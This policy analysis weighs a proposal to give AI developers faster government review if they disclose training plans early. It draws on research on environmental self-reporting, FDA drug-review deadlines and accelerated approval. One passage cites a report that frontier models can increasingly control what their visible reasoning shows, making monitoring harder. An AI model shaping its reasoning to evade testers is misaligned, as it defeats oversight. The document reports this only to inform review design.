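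Even reports of minor violations can reveal something about the company that makes them. In the working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with others that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. After facilities reported themselves, their accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, fell by 20 percent relative to their matches. Inspections fell by 17 percent.

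The improvement appeared only at facilities with clean records, where accidental releases fell by 23 percent. The fall at facilities with recent violations was 7 percent, which was not statistically significant. Inspectors seem to have noticed the difference, because they cut visits to facilities with clean records by 23 percent and did not measurably cut visits to the others. In the version published under the same title, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the lighter enforcement appeared to be warranted.

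Matching cannot rule out that the companies that confessed would have improved anyway, perhaps under a new manager. The pattern of inspections is also unsettled. *The consequences of environmental self-policing*, which covers hazardous waste rather than air pollution, found that self-policing reduced inspections more for facilities with poor records than for those with good ones. Regulators may not always know which volunteers deserve their trust.

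Toffel and Short explain that a confession is a useful signal because admitting a violation invites attention, which a company with worse secrets may want to avoid. Many voluntary programmes ask for so little that any company can join. The EPA told prospective members of its WasteWise recycling programme that "the amount of time and money you invest is up to you". Filing a vague training plan would be just as easy. A plan that named the tests, and the scores at which the developer would stop, would be a better signal because the developer might later have to admit that its model had crossed a limit.

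The size of the reward matters too. American states have offered companies different degrees of protection for violations they report themselves. Guerrero and Innes, in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, found that limited immunity reduced pollution and sweeping immunity increased it, probably because a company with little to fear after confessing has less reason to avoid the violation. This is a reason to offer developers a modestly shorter review rather than an exemption.

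These environmental findings all concern past violations, which an inspector can check. They come from hundreds or thousands of facilities, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. The figures should not be applied to AI, though the incentives behind them probably apply there too.

### The case for voluntary vetting

The clearest argument that AI developers would volunteer appeared a month before the June 2026 order, in *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026). It starts from the president's lack of legal power to force a company to hand over an AI model. The best candidate for a source of that power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical materials and collect information about industry. Ball and Frazier argue that forcing a handover fits none of these purposes.

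Under the proposal, developers would voluntarily give CAISI their models two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model could threaten critical infrastructure, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If a significant incident appeared imminent, that agency's director could draw on an existing emergency fund to help governments and companies repair their defences. The weeks of notice could be valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take a person 20 hours.

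Ball and Frazier give developers two reasons to agree. First, a company that skipped testing would face a terrible headline if its model then caused a wave of cyberattacks. In their hypothetical example, a company releases a model just before the November elections, and politicians then claim that hackers used it against election systems. Second, cooperation might keep a compulsory scheme "off the table".

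The first reason is persuasive for a famous company with large customers, but much less so for one the public doesn't know. Their own legal analysis weakens the second, because a president who cannot lawfully compel testing poses little threat. Congress could pass a law, but a developer might reasonably doubt that it would do so soon. However, the export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the government had other ways to apply pressure.

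Ball and Frazier's proposal also involves much less disclosure than the bargain does. A developer would share a finished model for a few weeks and would not have to reveal its plans months earlier. Even so, they warn that companies would stop cooperating if the government let that information leak. Companies would have more to lose if a training plan leaked.

### Who would stay outside

The companies most likely to join are those that already cooperate, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which have testing agreements with CAISI and signed the EU's Code of Practice. If no others joined, governments would be giving faster review in exchange for cooperation they largely get already, though they might get the information earlier.

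Makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to recruit. The August framework reportedly covers only closed models, so they could not join it. Even under a compulsory review, many of them may care less about 30 days, since not all of them sell access to their models. The public has more at stake with open models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have copied. A full review before release would therefore matter most for the models whose makers have the least reason to volunteer.

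A foreign developer would have to give its training plans to the American government, which its own government might forbid. In return it would get earlier access to the American market. That could be valuable to a company selling an online service to American businesses, but it would be worth almost nothing to one that posted its model's weights on a server abroad, because Americans could download them whether or not a regulator had finished its review.

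New entrants have mixed incentives. A young company that is short of money may need an early launch more than an established rival does, but it has fewer lawyers to prepare the filing and may learn late that its model counts as a frontier model. Toffel and Short suggest admitting only companies with good records to voluntary programmes, which fits their evidence but would shut out companies with no record. An AI regulator could instead let any newcomer file, give its first model the ordinary 60-day review, and offer the shorter review from the second model onwards.

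### Whether the fast lane frees reviewers

Supporters of voluntary programmes often argue that time saved on trustworthy companies can go to riskier ones. Toffel and Short found that inspectors did visit self-reporting facilities less. But GAO concluded that expanding the workplace programme took staff away from enforcing the rules at other worksites, because they were needed to recruit, visit and monitor members.

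An AI fast lane could save the regulator time or take up more of it. Reading training plans, meeting developers and preparing tests all take time, and the same few specialists would probably do this work and the final reviews. The fast lane would save time overall only if the early work took less time than it cut from the later review.

The regulator would also need legal access to the riskier models. Under a voluntary system, reviewers who saved a month on one model could not spend it on another whose developer had declined to share it, unless they waited for the public release. The saved time becomes useful if every frontier model must pass a review and early filing changes only how long that review takes. The regulator could then spend longer on developers that had filed nothing. It could also give an occasional fast-lane model, chosen at random, the full 60-day review, so that a developer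 that filed a misleading plan would still run a real risk of being caught.

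## Shorter review clocks and safety problems found after approval

A shorter review does no harm if reviewers would have found nothing important in the extra weeks. The best evidence on this comes from the FDA, which has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992.

### Staff and deadlines from the same law

*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) reports that by the late 1980s the FDA typically took 2.6 years to review a new drug, despite the 180-day limit Congress had set in 1962. AIDS activists and other groups pressed for faster access. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines.

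Companies paid a fee with each application, and the FDA had to spend the money on reviewing new drugs. The fee had reached $573,500 by 2004. The target for priority reviews was already six months, while the target for standard reviews began at twelve and later fell to today's ten. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed them.

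Grabowski and Wang cite an estimate that review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002, and that the law accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. According to the National Academies, fees supplied 42.5 percent of the centre's budget by 2006. The fees are also a possible source of industry influence.

Adding staff can speed up a review without lowering its quality, whereas tightening the deadline alone leaves reviewers less time to do the same work. Suppose a proper review takes 100 days of staff time. Two reviewers would finish it in 50 days and four in 25. If the regulator keeps two reviewers but sets a 25-day deadline, they can do only half the work. But extra staff cannot speed up every step. For example, a committee of outside experts still needs time to read the file and meet.

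Grabowski and Wang plot a drug's risk against its review time as a curve. A shorter review moves a drug along the curve towards higher risk, while extra staff lower the whole curve. The 1992 law both shortened reviews and added staff, so it could have made new drugs either safer or more dangerous.

The proposed AI trade includes a review deadline but not the fees that paid for extra staff at the FDA. Early disclosure would have to make up for the lack of extra staff by letting existing reviewers start preparing sooner.

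### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published the best-known study of the deadlines, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, in 2008. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they first looked for changes after the law in the pattern of approval times, using all new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They then compared drugs that the agency approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times.

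This comparison partly separates the effect of the deadline from that of the fee income. The agency reviewed every drug in it after 1992, when it was already collecting fees, so the extra staff should have helped both groups.

In the original results, 14 percent of drugs approved near their review deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

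The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, and its economists found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch". The corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

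The near-deadline drugs still looked three times as likely to have a severe problem, down from nearly five times. But the percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five missed warnings make a large difference.

Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports a different objection from Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, who said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, near-deadline approval would be normal and not a sign of haste. In the corrected data, though, only 28 percent of drugs were in the near-deadline group.

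The two sides may have been counting from different dates. The 2012 follow-up describes a clock that starts when a company first submits a drug. On that count, a drug the FDA rejected and later approved would usually fall outside the near-deadline group, even if the second decision came on the last permitted day. Such a drug would also have had months of extra scrutiny, and its maker would have had a chance to fix any problems. The comparison may therefore partly reflect the benefit of a second review rather than the harm of a rushed first one.

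### The 2012 follow-up

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with more years of data. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 through 2008. They estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a still-pending drug in each month of its review.

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. It stayed fairly likely in the seventh month, then fell sharply in the eighth. Before the law, unusually few approvals had come in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it, although the drop after month 10 was less certain. There is no obvious medical reason for the peak to move with the deadline.

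Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs the FDA approved after 1992 and counted an approval as near-deadline if it came in the deadline month or the month before. They adjusted for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease, and how many approvals the company had already received.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others |
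|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times the odds |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds |
| Safety alerts | About 70 percent more |
| Discontinued form or dose | 1.5 times the odds, not statistically significant |

The estimate for withdrawals is large but very imprecise because withdrawals are so rare. Its margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 32 times the odds, compared with roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for black box warnings. The deadline effect on the three safety measures was about the same for priority and standard drugs.

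The study also offers some evidence of what reviewers cut. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about rushing to finalise labels at the end of a review and having too little time to consult outside advisers. After the deadlines came in, the agency sent fewer drugs to advisory committees before approving them. Near-deadline drugs seemed less likely than others to go to a committee, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Reviewers may have read the main evidence properly but run short of time for the last steps, such as deciding what to warn doctors about.

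A harder problem is that the FDA may approve easy drugs early and leave doubtful ones until the deadline. The doubtful drugs would then have more safety problems whatever the deadline was. Carpenter and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other points in the review, but matching can't account for differences missing from the data, such as a reviewer's private unease about a drug.

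FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argue that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they reran the analysis with cleaned data and additional variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They worked for the agency under criticism, which is a reason for some caution, but their objections concern data that anyone can check.

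A later study by a different team, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017), also found a link. It examined all 222 novel drugs and biological products the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (margin of error 1.2 to 3.1). Drugs whose reviews took less than 200 days had less than half the rate of others.

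A rule that faster reviews are more dangerous cannot explain both results. The quickest reviews probably went to drugs with clear evidence and few open questions. The danger seems more likely to come from deciding by a fixed date while doubts remain, although Downing's study does not rule out that drugs approved this way were riskier from the start.

### Whether faster reviews harmed patients overall

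Studies of total review time, as opposed to nearness to a deadline, have reached conflicting answers.

Grabowski and Wang followed 293 drugs that the FDA approved from 1992 through 2002. They counted reports of serious reactions in the year of launch and the next two years, adjusting for sales, patients' age and sex, the type of drug and how novel it was. Shorter reviews were not associated with a higher number of serious reactions or hospital stays. One version of the analysis associated a one-year-shorter review with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug per year, but they suspected that a few unusual drugs caused this result.

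A drug's novelty mattered much more than the speed of its review. Priority drugs had about 57 more serious reports a year than comparable standard drugs, and the average for all drugs was 60. Drugs already sold abroad for a year had about 20 fewer reports than those launched first in the United States, presumably because American regulators and doctors could learn from foreign patients. Releasing an AI model to a few vetted partners before the public might give a regulator a similar benefit, though such a small group would reveal less than a whole country of users.

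Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. The study covered drugs approved from 1990 through 2001 and adjusted for many of the same factors, including sales, novelty, patients' age and earlier launches abroad. It found that faster reviews were associated with a greater number of serious adverse reactions. After accounting for speed, it found little association between user fees and reactions, which suggests that any harm came from the pace of review rather than its funding.

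Both studies rely on reports that doctors and others choose to send to the FDA, and many reactions go unreported. They also cover slightly different years and use different statistical models. Both are careful analyses of overlapping sets of drugs, but their results differ on whether there is an effect, so the effect is probably not very large, or the data are too poor to show it.

Faster review might still be worthwhile if it made drugs less safe but got useful ones to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster access made possible by the law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one more year of life for one person) and that at most 56,000 were lost. They reached that upper limit by blaming the law for every drug that companies had submitted under it and later had to withdraw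 for safety reasons, and by assuming that none of those drugs had helped anyone.

These assumptions favor the law's critics, but the estimate counts harm only from withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious new warnings. It also depends on the estimated harm from a few drugs, above all Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44 percent of those patients died, and each lost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies a loss of more than 600,000 life-years. That is about twice the largest benefit that Philipson and colleagues found from the whole law.

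Nobody has shown that a longer review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so it would be wrong to attribute all those deaths to the deadlines. The case does show that one mistake with a very popular product can outweigh years of good decisions. This lesson probably applies to AI, because a few models serve enormous numbers of people. The estimated benefits of faster drug review are harder to apply to AI, because a patient with cancer may die while waiting for a drug, whereas customers waiting an extra 30 days for a new model can usually keep using the previous one.

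### Safety records of expedited and ordinary drugs

Mostaghim and colleagues (2017) compared drugs that took an expedited route to market with ordinary ones, and *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports their figures. Lexchin looked for changes over time in Canada in *How safe are new drugs?* The most recent study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026), covers only drugs that received accelerated approval.

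| Study | Drugs | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 US drugs approved 2001–2010 | Accelerated approval against other approvals | 2.2 times the rate of safety events |
| Mostaghim and colleagues | 382 US drugs approved 1997–2016 | Expedited routes against the ordinary route | 0.94 safety changes to the label a year, against 0.68 |
| Lexchin | New drugs approved in Canada 1990–2009 | Four five-year periods | 4.2 percent withdrawn, with no change over time |
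| *Postmarket Safety Actions* | 52 US cancer drugs given accelerated approval 2011–2020 | None | 69 percent had a later safety action |

The American comparisons show a similar pattern. Mostaghim and colleagues found that expedited drugs had 38 percent more safety changes to their labels each year than non-expedited drugs, and 48 percent more changes to the parts carrying the most serious warnings, such as black box warnings. But the expedited group includes both programmes that shorten the review and programmes that accept less evidence, so these figures cannot show which caused the difference.

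The evidence behind an approval may well matter more than the length of the review, because a few more weeks of review would not supply a missing randomised trial. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) describes a study in which new uses of cancer drugs were significantly more likely to need later label changes for common side effects if no randomised trial had supported their approval.

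The 69 percent figure for cancer drugs is not directly comparable with the 32 percent of drugs that had a safety event in Downing's study, because the two studies counted different things. The cancer study counted any new entry in the label's "warnings and precautions", and 33 of the 52 drugs had one. Only six received a new black box warning, and companies withdrew two for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of ordinary cancer drugs, so it cannot show whether the fast route made any difference.

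Warnings also take a long time to appear. Downing and colleagues followed drugs for a median of 11.7 years and recorded three withdrawals, 61 black box warnings and 59 safety communications, according to HealthDay. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. In the cancer study it was 2.2 years, and a quarter of the drugs with a safety action had the first one within about 16 months.

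An AI regulator could not wait that long to learn whether its shorter reviews were working, because developers may replace a model within months. Problems might also appear sooner than they do with drugs, since millions of people can start using a new model on the same day. But the small number of frontier models would still make the effect of shorter reviews hard to measure. Researchers had data on more than 300 drugs and still could not agree on the effect of a deadline. A regulator that reviewed 20 models a year would need more than 15 years to review that many.

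### What a new warning can mean

A drug may have more warnings because more people take it, even if it is no more dangerous. Suppose two drugs each harm one patient in 5,000, but 50,000 people take the first and a million take the second. The first will harm about ten people and the second about 200, so doctors are much more likely to notice the problem with the second.

Closer monitoring has the same effect. In Canada, reports of adverse reactions rose by 799 percent from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107 percent. Lexchin doubts that drugs had become more harmful, since the share withdrawn had not changed. Monitoring may have improved while the review before sale became less strict, so that the two changes cancelled out. Telling these explanations apart would require the Canadian regulator's internal documents.

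Giving a regulator more power to monitor drugs after approval does not always produce earlier warnings. A 2007 law let the FDA require label changes and post-approval studies. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time to the first safety action, though some kinds of action did come earlier.

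Sicker patients and riskier treatments can also explain part of the gap. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* examined 214 drugs for rare diseases. Drugs with priority review had more severe safety events in a simple comparison, but priority review was not an independent predictor when the researchers considered all the factors together. The best predictor was a black box warning already in place at approval, which suggests that the FDA often knew which drugs were dangerous and approved them because the patients had few alternatives.

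These warnings still matter. Carpenter and colleagues found that each safety withdrawal was associated with nearly 30,000 additional reports of deaths, though they treat the figure as only suggestive because a report does not prove that the drug caused the death. Early trial reports can also miss harms that take longer to appear. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, a July 2026 comparison of initial and updated reports from the same cancer trials, concludes that the safety results available at approval tend to understate how much more harmful a new drug is than the treatment it replaces.

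If an AI regulator monitored fast-lane models more closely, as it probably should, those models would appear to have more problems. A regulator that wanted credit for its fast lane would then have a reason to monitor them less closely.

### OpenAI's proposal for a review deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a deadline for AI reviews. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model.

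CAISI would have to finish its review within a period set by law, though the proposal doesn't specify how many days. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. It also argues against making one institution the sole gatekeeper, and would let developers bring in outside testers before or during CAISI's review. Some time limit on review is reasonable, because without one an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely without having to say what was wrong with it.

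Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, objects that the proposed rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. If a review ends in automatic permission, a model is released because the regulator had too much to do, which Khan says "inverts the usual precautionary logic". Khan accepts that keeping a government censor away from releases is a legitimate aim. But in the worst cases, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, making the developer pay afterwards would not undo the harm.

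Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. Most of the money would have to go to staff. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, and Khan expects that at that level a shortage of experts, whom AI companies also want to hire, would limit CAISI more than a shortage of computing power.

The FDA's deadlines work differently from OpenAI's because a company still cannot sell its drug when the FDA is late. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* reports that companies have complained about this, and that an industry consultant urged the agency to give them a new target date instead of leaving applications "in limbo". OpenAI's rule is closer to the 1938 drug law, which let a company start selling a new drug if the FDA had not refused it within 60 days.

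The deadline studies therefore apply only in part. An FDA reviewer who has doubts may be tempted to approve a drug to meet a deadline. CAISI's staff would not decide on approval, so they would have less reason to hide their doubts. They would be more likely to leave a test unfinished. Since CAISI could not stop a release, the public's main loss from a missed deadline would be the findings that the developer would otherwise have had to publish and answer.

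Suppose three developers deliver models in the same week, the legal limit is 30 days, and CAISI has enough people to test only two properly. Under OpenAI's rule, the third developer could release a model that the government hadn't finished testing. With a single 15-day extension, CAISI could move staff to the third model as soon as they finished the first two. Early notice of all three models would help more than either rule, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't require it for the evaluation.

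An extension would need limits, or it would bring back the open-ended wait that OpenAI fears. The rules could require CAISI to name any unfinished tests and publish its findings so far. The clock should also start only when the developer has supplied everything the testers need, and pause while they wait for its answers. Otherwise a developer could shorten its review by replying slowly.

It would be hard to choose what to drop from a shorter review. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Testers who cannot trust a model's written reasoning will probably need to run more trials of its behavior, which takes time. The drug record suggests that the last steps of a review are most at risk when time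 is short. In an AI review, the last step would often be retesting the model to see whether the developer's fix for a flaw worked.

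## Approval on early evidence, follow-up trials and withdrawals

A regulator short of time can also let a product go on sale and ask for the missing evidence later. The FDA has done this since 1992 under accelerated approval, so there are three decades of data on whether companies still provide the evidence they promised once they can sell the product.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created accelerated approval to speed up access to HIV drugs, after patients pressed it to be more flexible. A trial that waited to count deaths would have produced results too late for many of the people who needed the drug. Cancer drugs now receive 85 percent of accelerated approvals, according to Fortune's *Cancer drugs unproven years after accelerated approval* (2024).

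To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company tests the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint, often in a small trial. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval and later full approval. The initial trials had a median of 143 patients, and 69 percent had no comparison group.

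The FDA permits a drug's sale if early evidence is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Neither federal law nor the agency has defined "reasonably likely," according to the health department inspector general's report *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025).

The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval. If it fails, the company can give up the approval or the FDA can withdraw it. The FDA decides on each use of a drug separately, so a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for another. From 1992 through 2022, the FDA granted accelerated approval to 166 uses of cancer drugs. Tibau and colleagues found that 102 of these uses had full approval by August 2024, 30 no longer had approval, and 34 still had only accelerated approval.

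### What patients gain by not waiting

Accelerated approval was at its best with imatinib, a drug that substantially improved survival in chronic myeloid leukaemia and reached patients sooner because of the programme. Across the programme, drugs have reached the market about three years earlier than they would have by the ordinary route.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, a total of 76,000 more years of life. About 179,000 of these patients received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted from 2012 through 2020, before the FDA had made a final decision on those uses, and they gained about five months each on average.

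Three approvals, for one melanoma drug and two lung cancer drugs, produced 68 percent of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17 percent took drugs for uses that later lost their approval. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

These results show why the follow-up trials matter. A regulator that approves many uncertain products to find a few excellent ones needs a reliable way to remove the rest. The FDA may still have been right to approve the weaker drugs, because nobody knew in advance which three would do so well.

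Drug companies argue that the benefits are broader. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the accelerated drugs it covered had better outcomes in ordinary practice than existing treatments. Most of the team worked for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. Patients who get a new drug may also differ from those who get an old one.

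### Why the follow-up trial loses its urgency

Before approval, a company earns nothing from a drug until it finishes its trial, but after accelerated approval it is already selling the drug and can lose that income if the trial goes badly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug earns $300 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of failing its confirmatory trial. If the drug fails, reporting the result after five years instead of two gives the company three more years of sales, worth $900 million. At a 40 percent chance of failure, the delay is worth $360 million on average. Recruitment also becomes harder, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have less reason to join a trial that might give them something else.

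AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 38 percent of conversions to regular approval came with permission to use the drug at an earlier stage of treatment, which usually means more patients. A company therefore has a reason to hurry its follow-up trial if it is confident in the drug, and to wait if it has doubts.

Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials showed longer survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the others. The gap is consistent with companies stalling, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a large benefit also shows up sooner in a trial than a small one.

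Many follow-up trials run late. The HHS inspector general's earlier report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2022), counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021, of which 104 had unfinished trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

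### What the FDA accepts as confirmation

Even a finished trial may not show what patients most want to know. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 through 2017, each for more than five years.

| Result after more than five years | Uses (of 46) |
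|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial showed longer life or better quality of life | 20 |
| Confirmatory trial showed neither | 19 |
| No result yet | 7 |

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 uses to ordinary approval, so at least nine conversions lacked a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life. Ten uses had lost their approval. Among all 48 conversions of drugs approved from 2013 through 2023, 19 were based on longer survival, 21 on a longer time before the cancer worsened, and seven on tumour shrinkage. The FDA granted the remaining conversion although the confirmatory trial had failed.

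An older study, *Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2019), reviewed 93 uses approved from 1992 through May 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 19 of them, improvement on a different surrogate for 20, and improvement on the same surrogate used for accelerated approval for 19. In *Cancer drugs approved quickly often fail to measure up later* (GBH, 2019), Bishal Gyawali, an oncologist on the team, asked how a surrogate that had not been enough for full approval could later count as proof.

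FDA staff had judged the programme a success on much the same record. In *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval*, an interview about the study, Gyawali describes a paper from the previous year in which they argued that it was working because companies had confirmed a benefit for 55 percent of uses. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as a benefit. Slowing a cancer can be worth something to a patient even if it doesn't extend life, and survival is hard to measure when patients go on to other treatments. Cliff accepts this for slow-growing cancers and recommends measuring quality of life instead. But the argument doesn't support a drug whose early and follow-up trials both showed only that it shrank tumours.

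Regular approval has the same weakness. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for wider uses that rested on surrogate endpoints. Accelerated approval at least requires the company to run another trial.

### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a hormone drug meant to prevent premature birth in women at higher risk of it. Its surrogate endpoint was a reduction in births before a particular week of pregnancy. FDA reviewers rejected the first application and asked for more trials. In the second round, several still opposed approval because they doubted that a confirmatory trial would be feasible. The statistical reviewer was uneasy about relying on a single trial but eventually agreed to leave most of the open questions to the confirmatory trial. The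 FDA approved Makena in 2011.

The results of the confirmatory trial came out in 2019, eight years later. They showed no benefit to patients and did not reproduce the reduction in early births that the approval was based on. A committee of outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal. The maker refused and called for further study, pointing out that these patients had no alternative.

The FDA announced in October 2020 that it intended to withdraw Makena's approval. The company asked for a hearing, which did not take place until October 2022. A second committee voted 14 to 1 against the drug, and the FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023. Patients had taken and paid for Makena for more than three years after the trial failed. For the last two and a half of those years, the FDA had already decided to withdraw the approval but had not completed the procedure.

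### Aduhelm, 2021 to 2024

Biogen tested Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, in two identical trials that measured patients' mental decline. It stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. Fuller data then showed that one had succeeded. The FDA worked with Biogen to explain why the results differed, and in November 2020 asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no and the other was uncertain.

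In June 2021 the agency instead granted accelerated approval because Aduhelm reduced amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain. It had never asked the advisers to vote on accelerated approval, and three of them resigned in protest. The FDA's statistical reviewer had objected that Biogen designed the trials to measure mental decline, not plaques. The heads of the drug centre and its new-drugs office overruled the objection, citing the evidence as a whole and patients' need for a treatment.

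Medicare did more than the FDA to limit the use of Aduhelm, restricting coverage in 2022 to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, which had about 1,000 patients at more than 200 sites, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. The trial will therefore not show whether the drug worked.

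Plaque removal may have been a sound surrogate. Lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug that removes plaques, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit later that year. The case against the Aduhelm decision is mainly procedural, because the FDA chose the surrogate after seeing the results.

The inspector general's 2025 report examined 24 accelerated approvals and found serious departures from normal procedure in three: Makena, Aduhelm and eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. Ten of the 24 were chosen because interviewees had raised concerns about them, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 over its review team's objections. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 and had not shown a benefit by 2024. Meanwhile, the FDA approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and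 one reviewer felt bound by the earlier decisions despite doubting the evidence. An AI regulator that accepts a weak test for one model could find it just as hard to refuse the next developer.

### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in a law signed on 29 December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025). If the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the agency can withdraw the approval through a quicker procedure. Companies must report progress every 180 days. RAPS reported that the agency also wants to agree on the trial's design soon after Phase 2, which is well before the company applies to sell the drug.

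Requiring confirmatory trials to start before accelerated approval is sensible. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs reached full approval in a median of 2.8 years if the trial had begun by then, and 5.6 years if it had not. Some of that gap probably reflects better-organised companies or more promising drugs.

Companies appear to be starting confirmatory trials on time. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete. The change may be smaller than it looks, since 79 percent of the cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues followed to full approval had also met this condition, nearly all of them before the law. Pink Sheet reported that the FDA has begun refusing drugs whose confirmatory trials are not far enough along.

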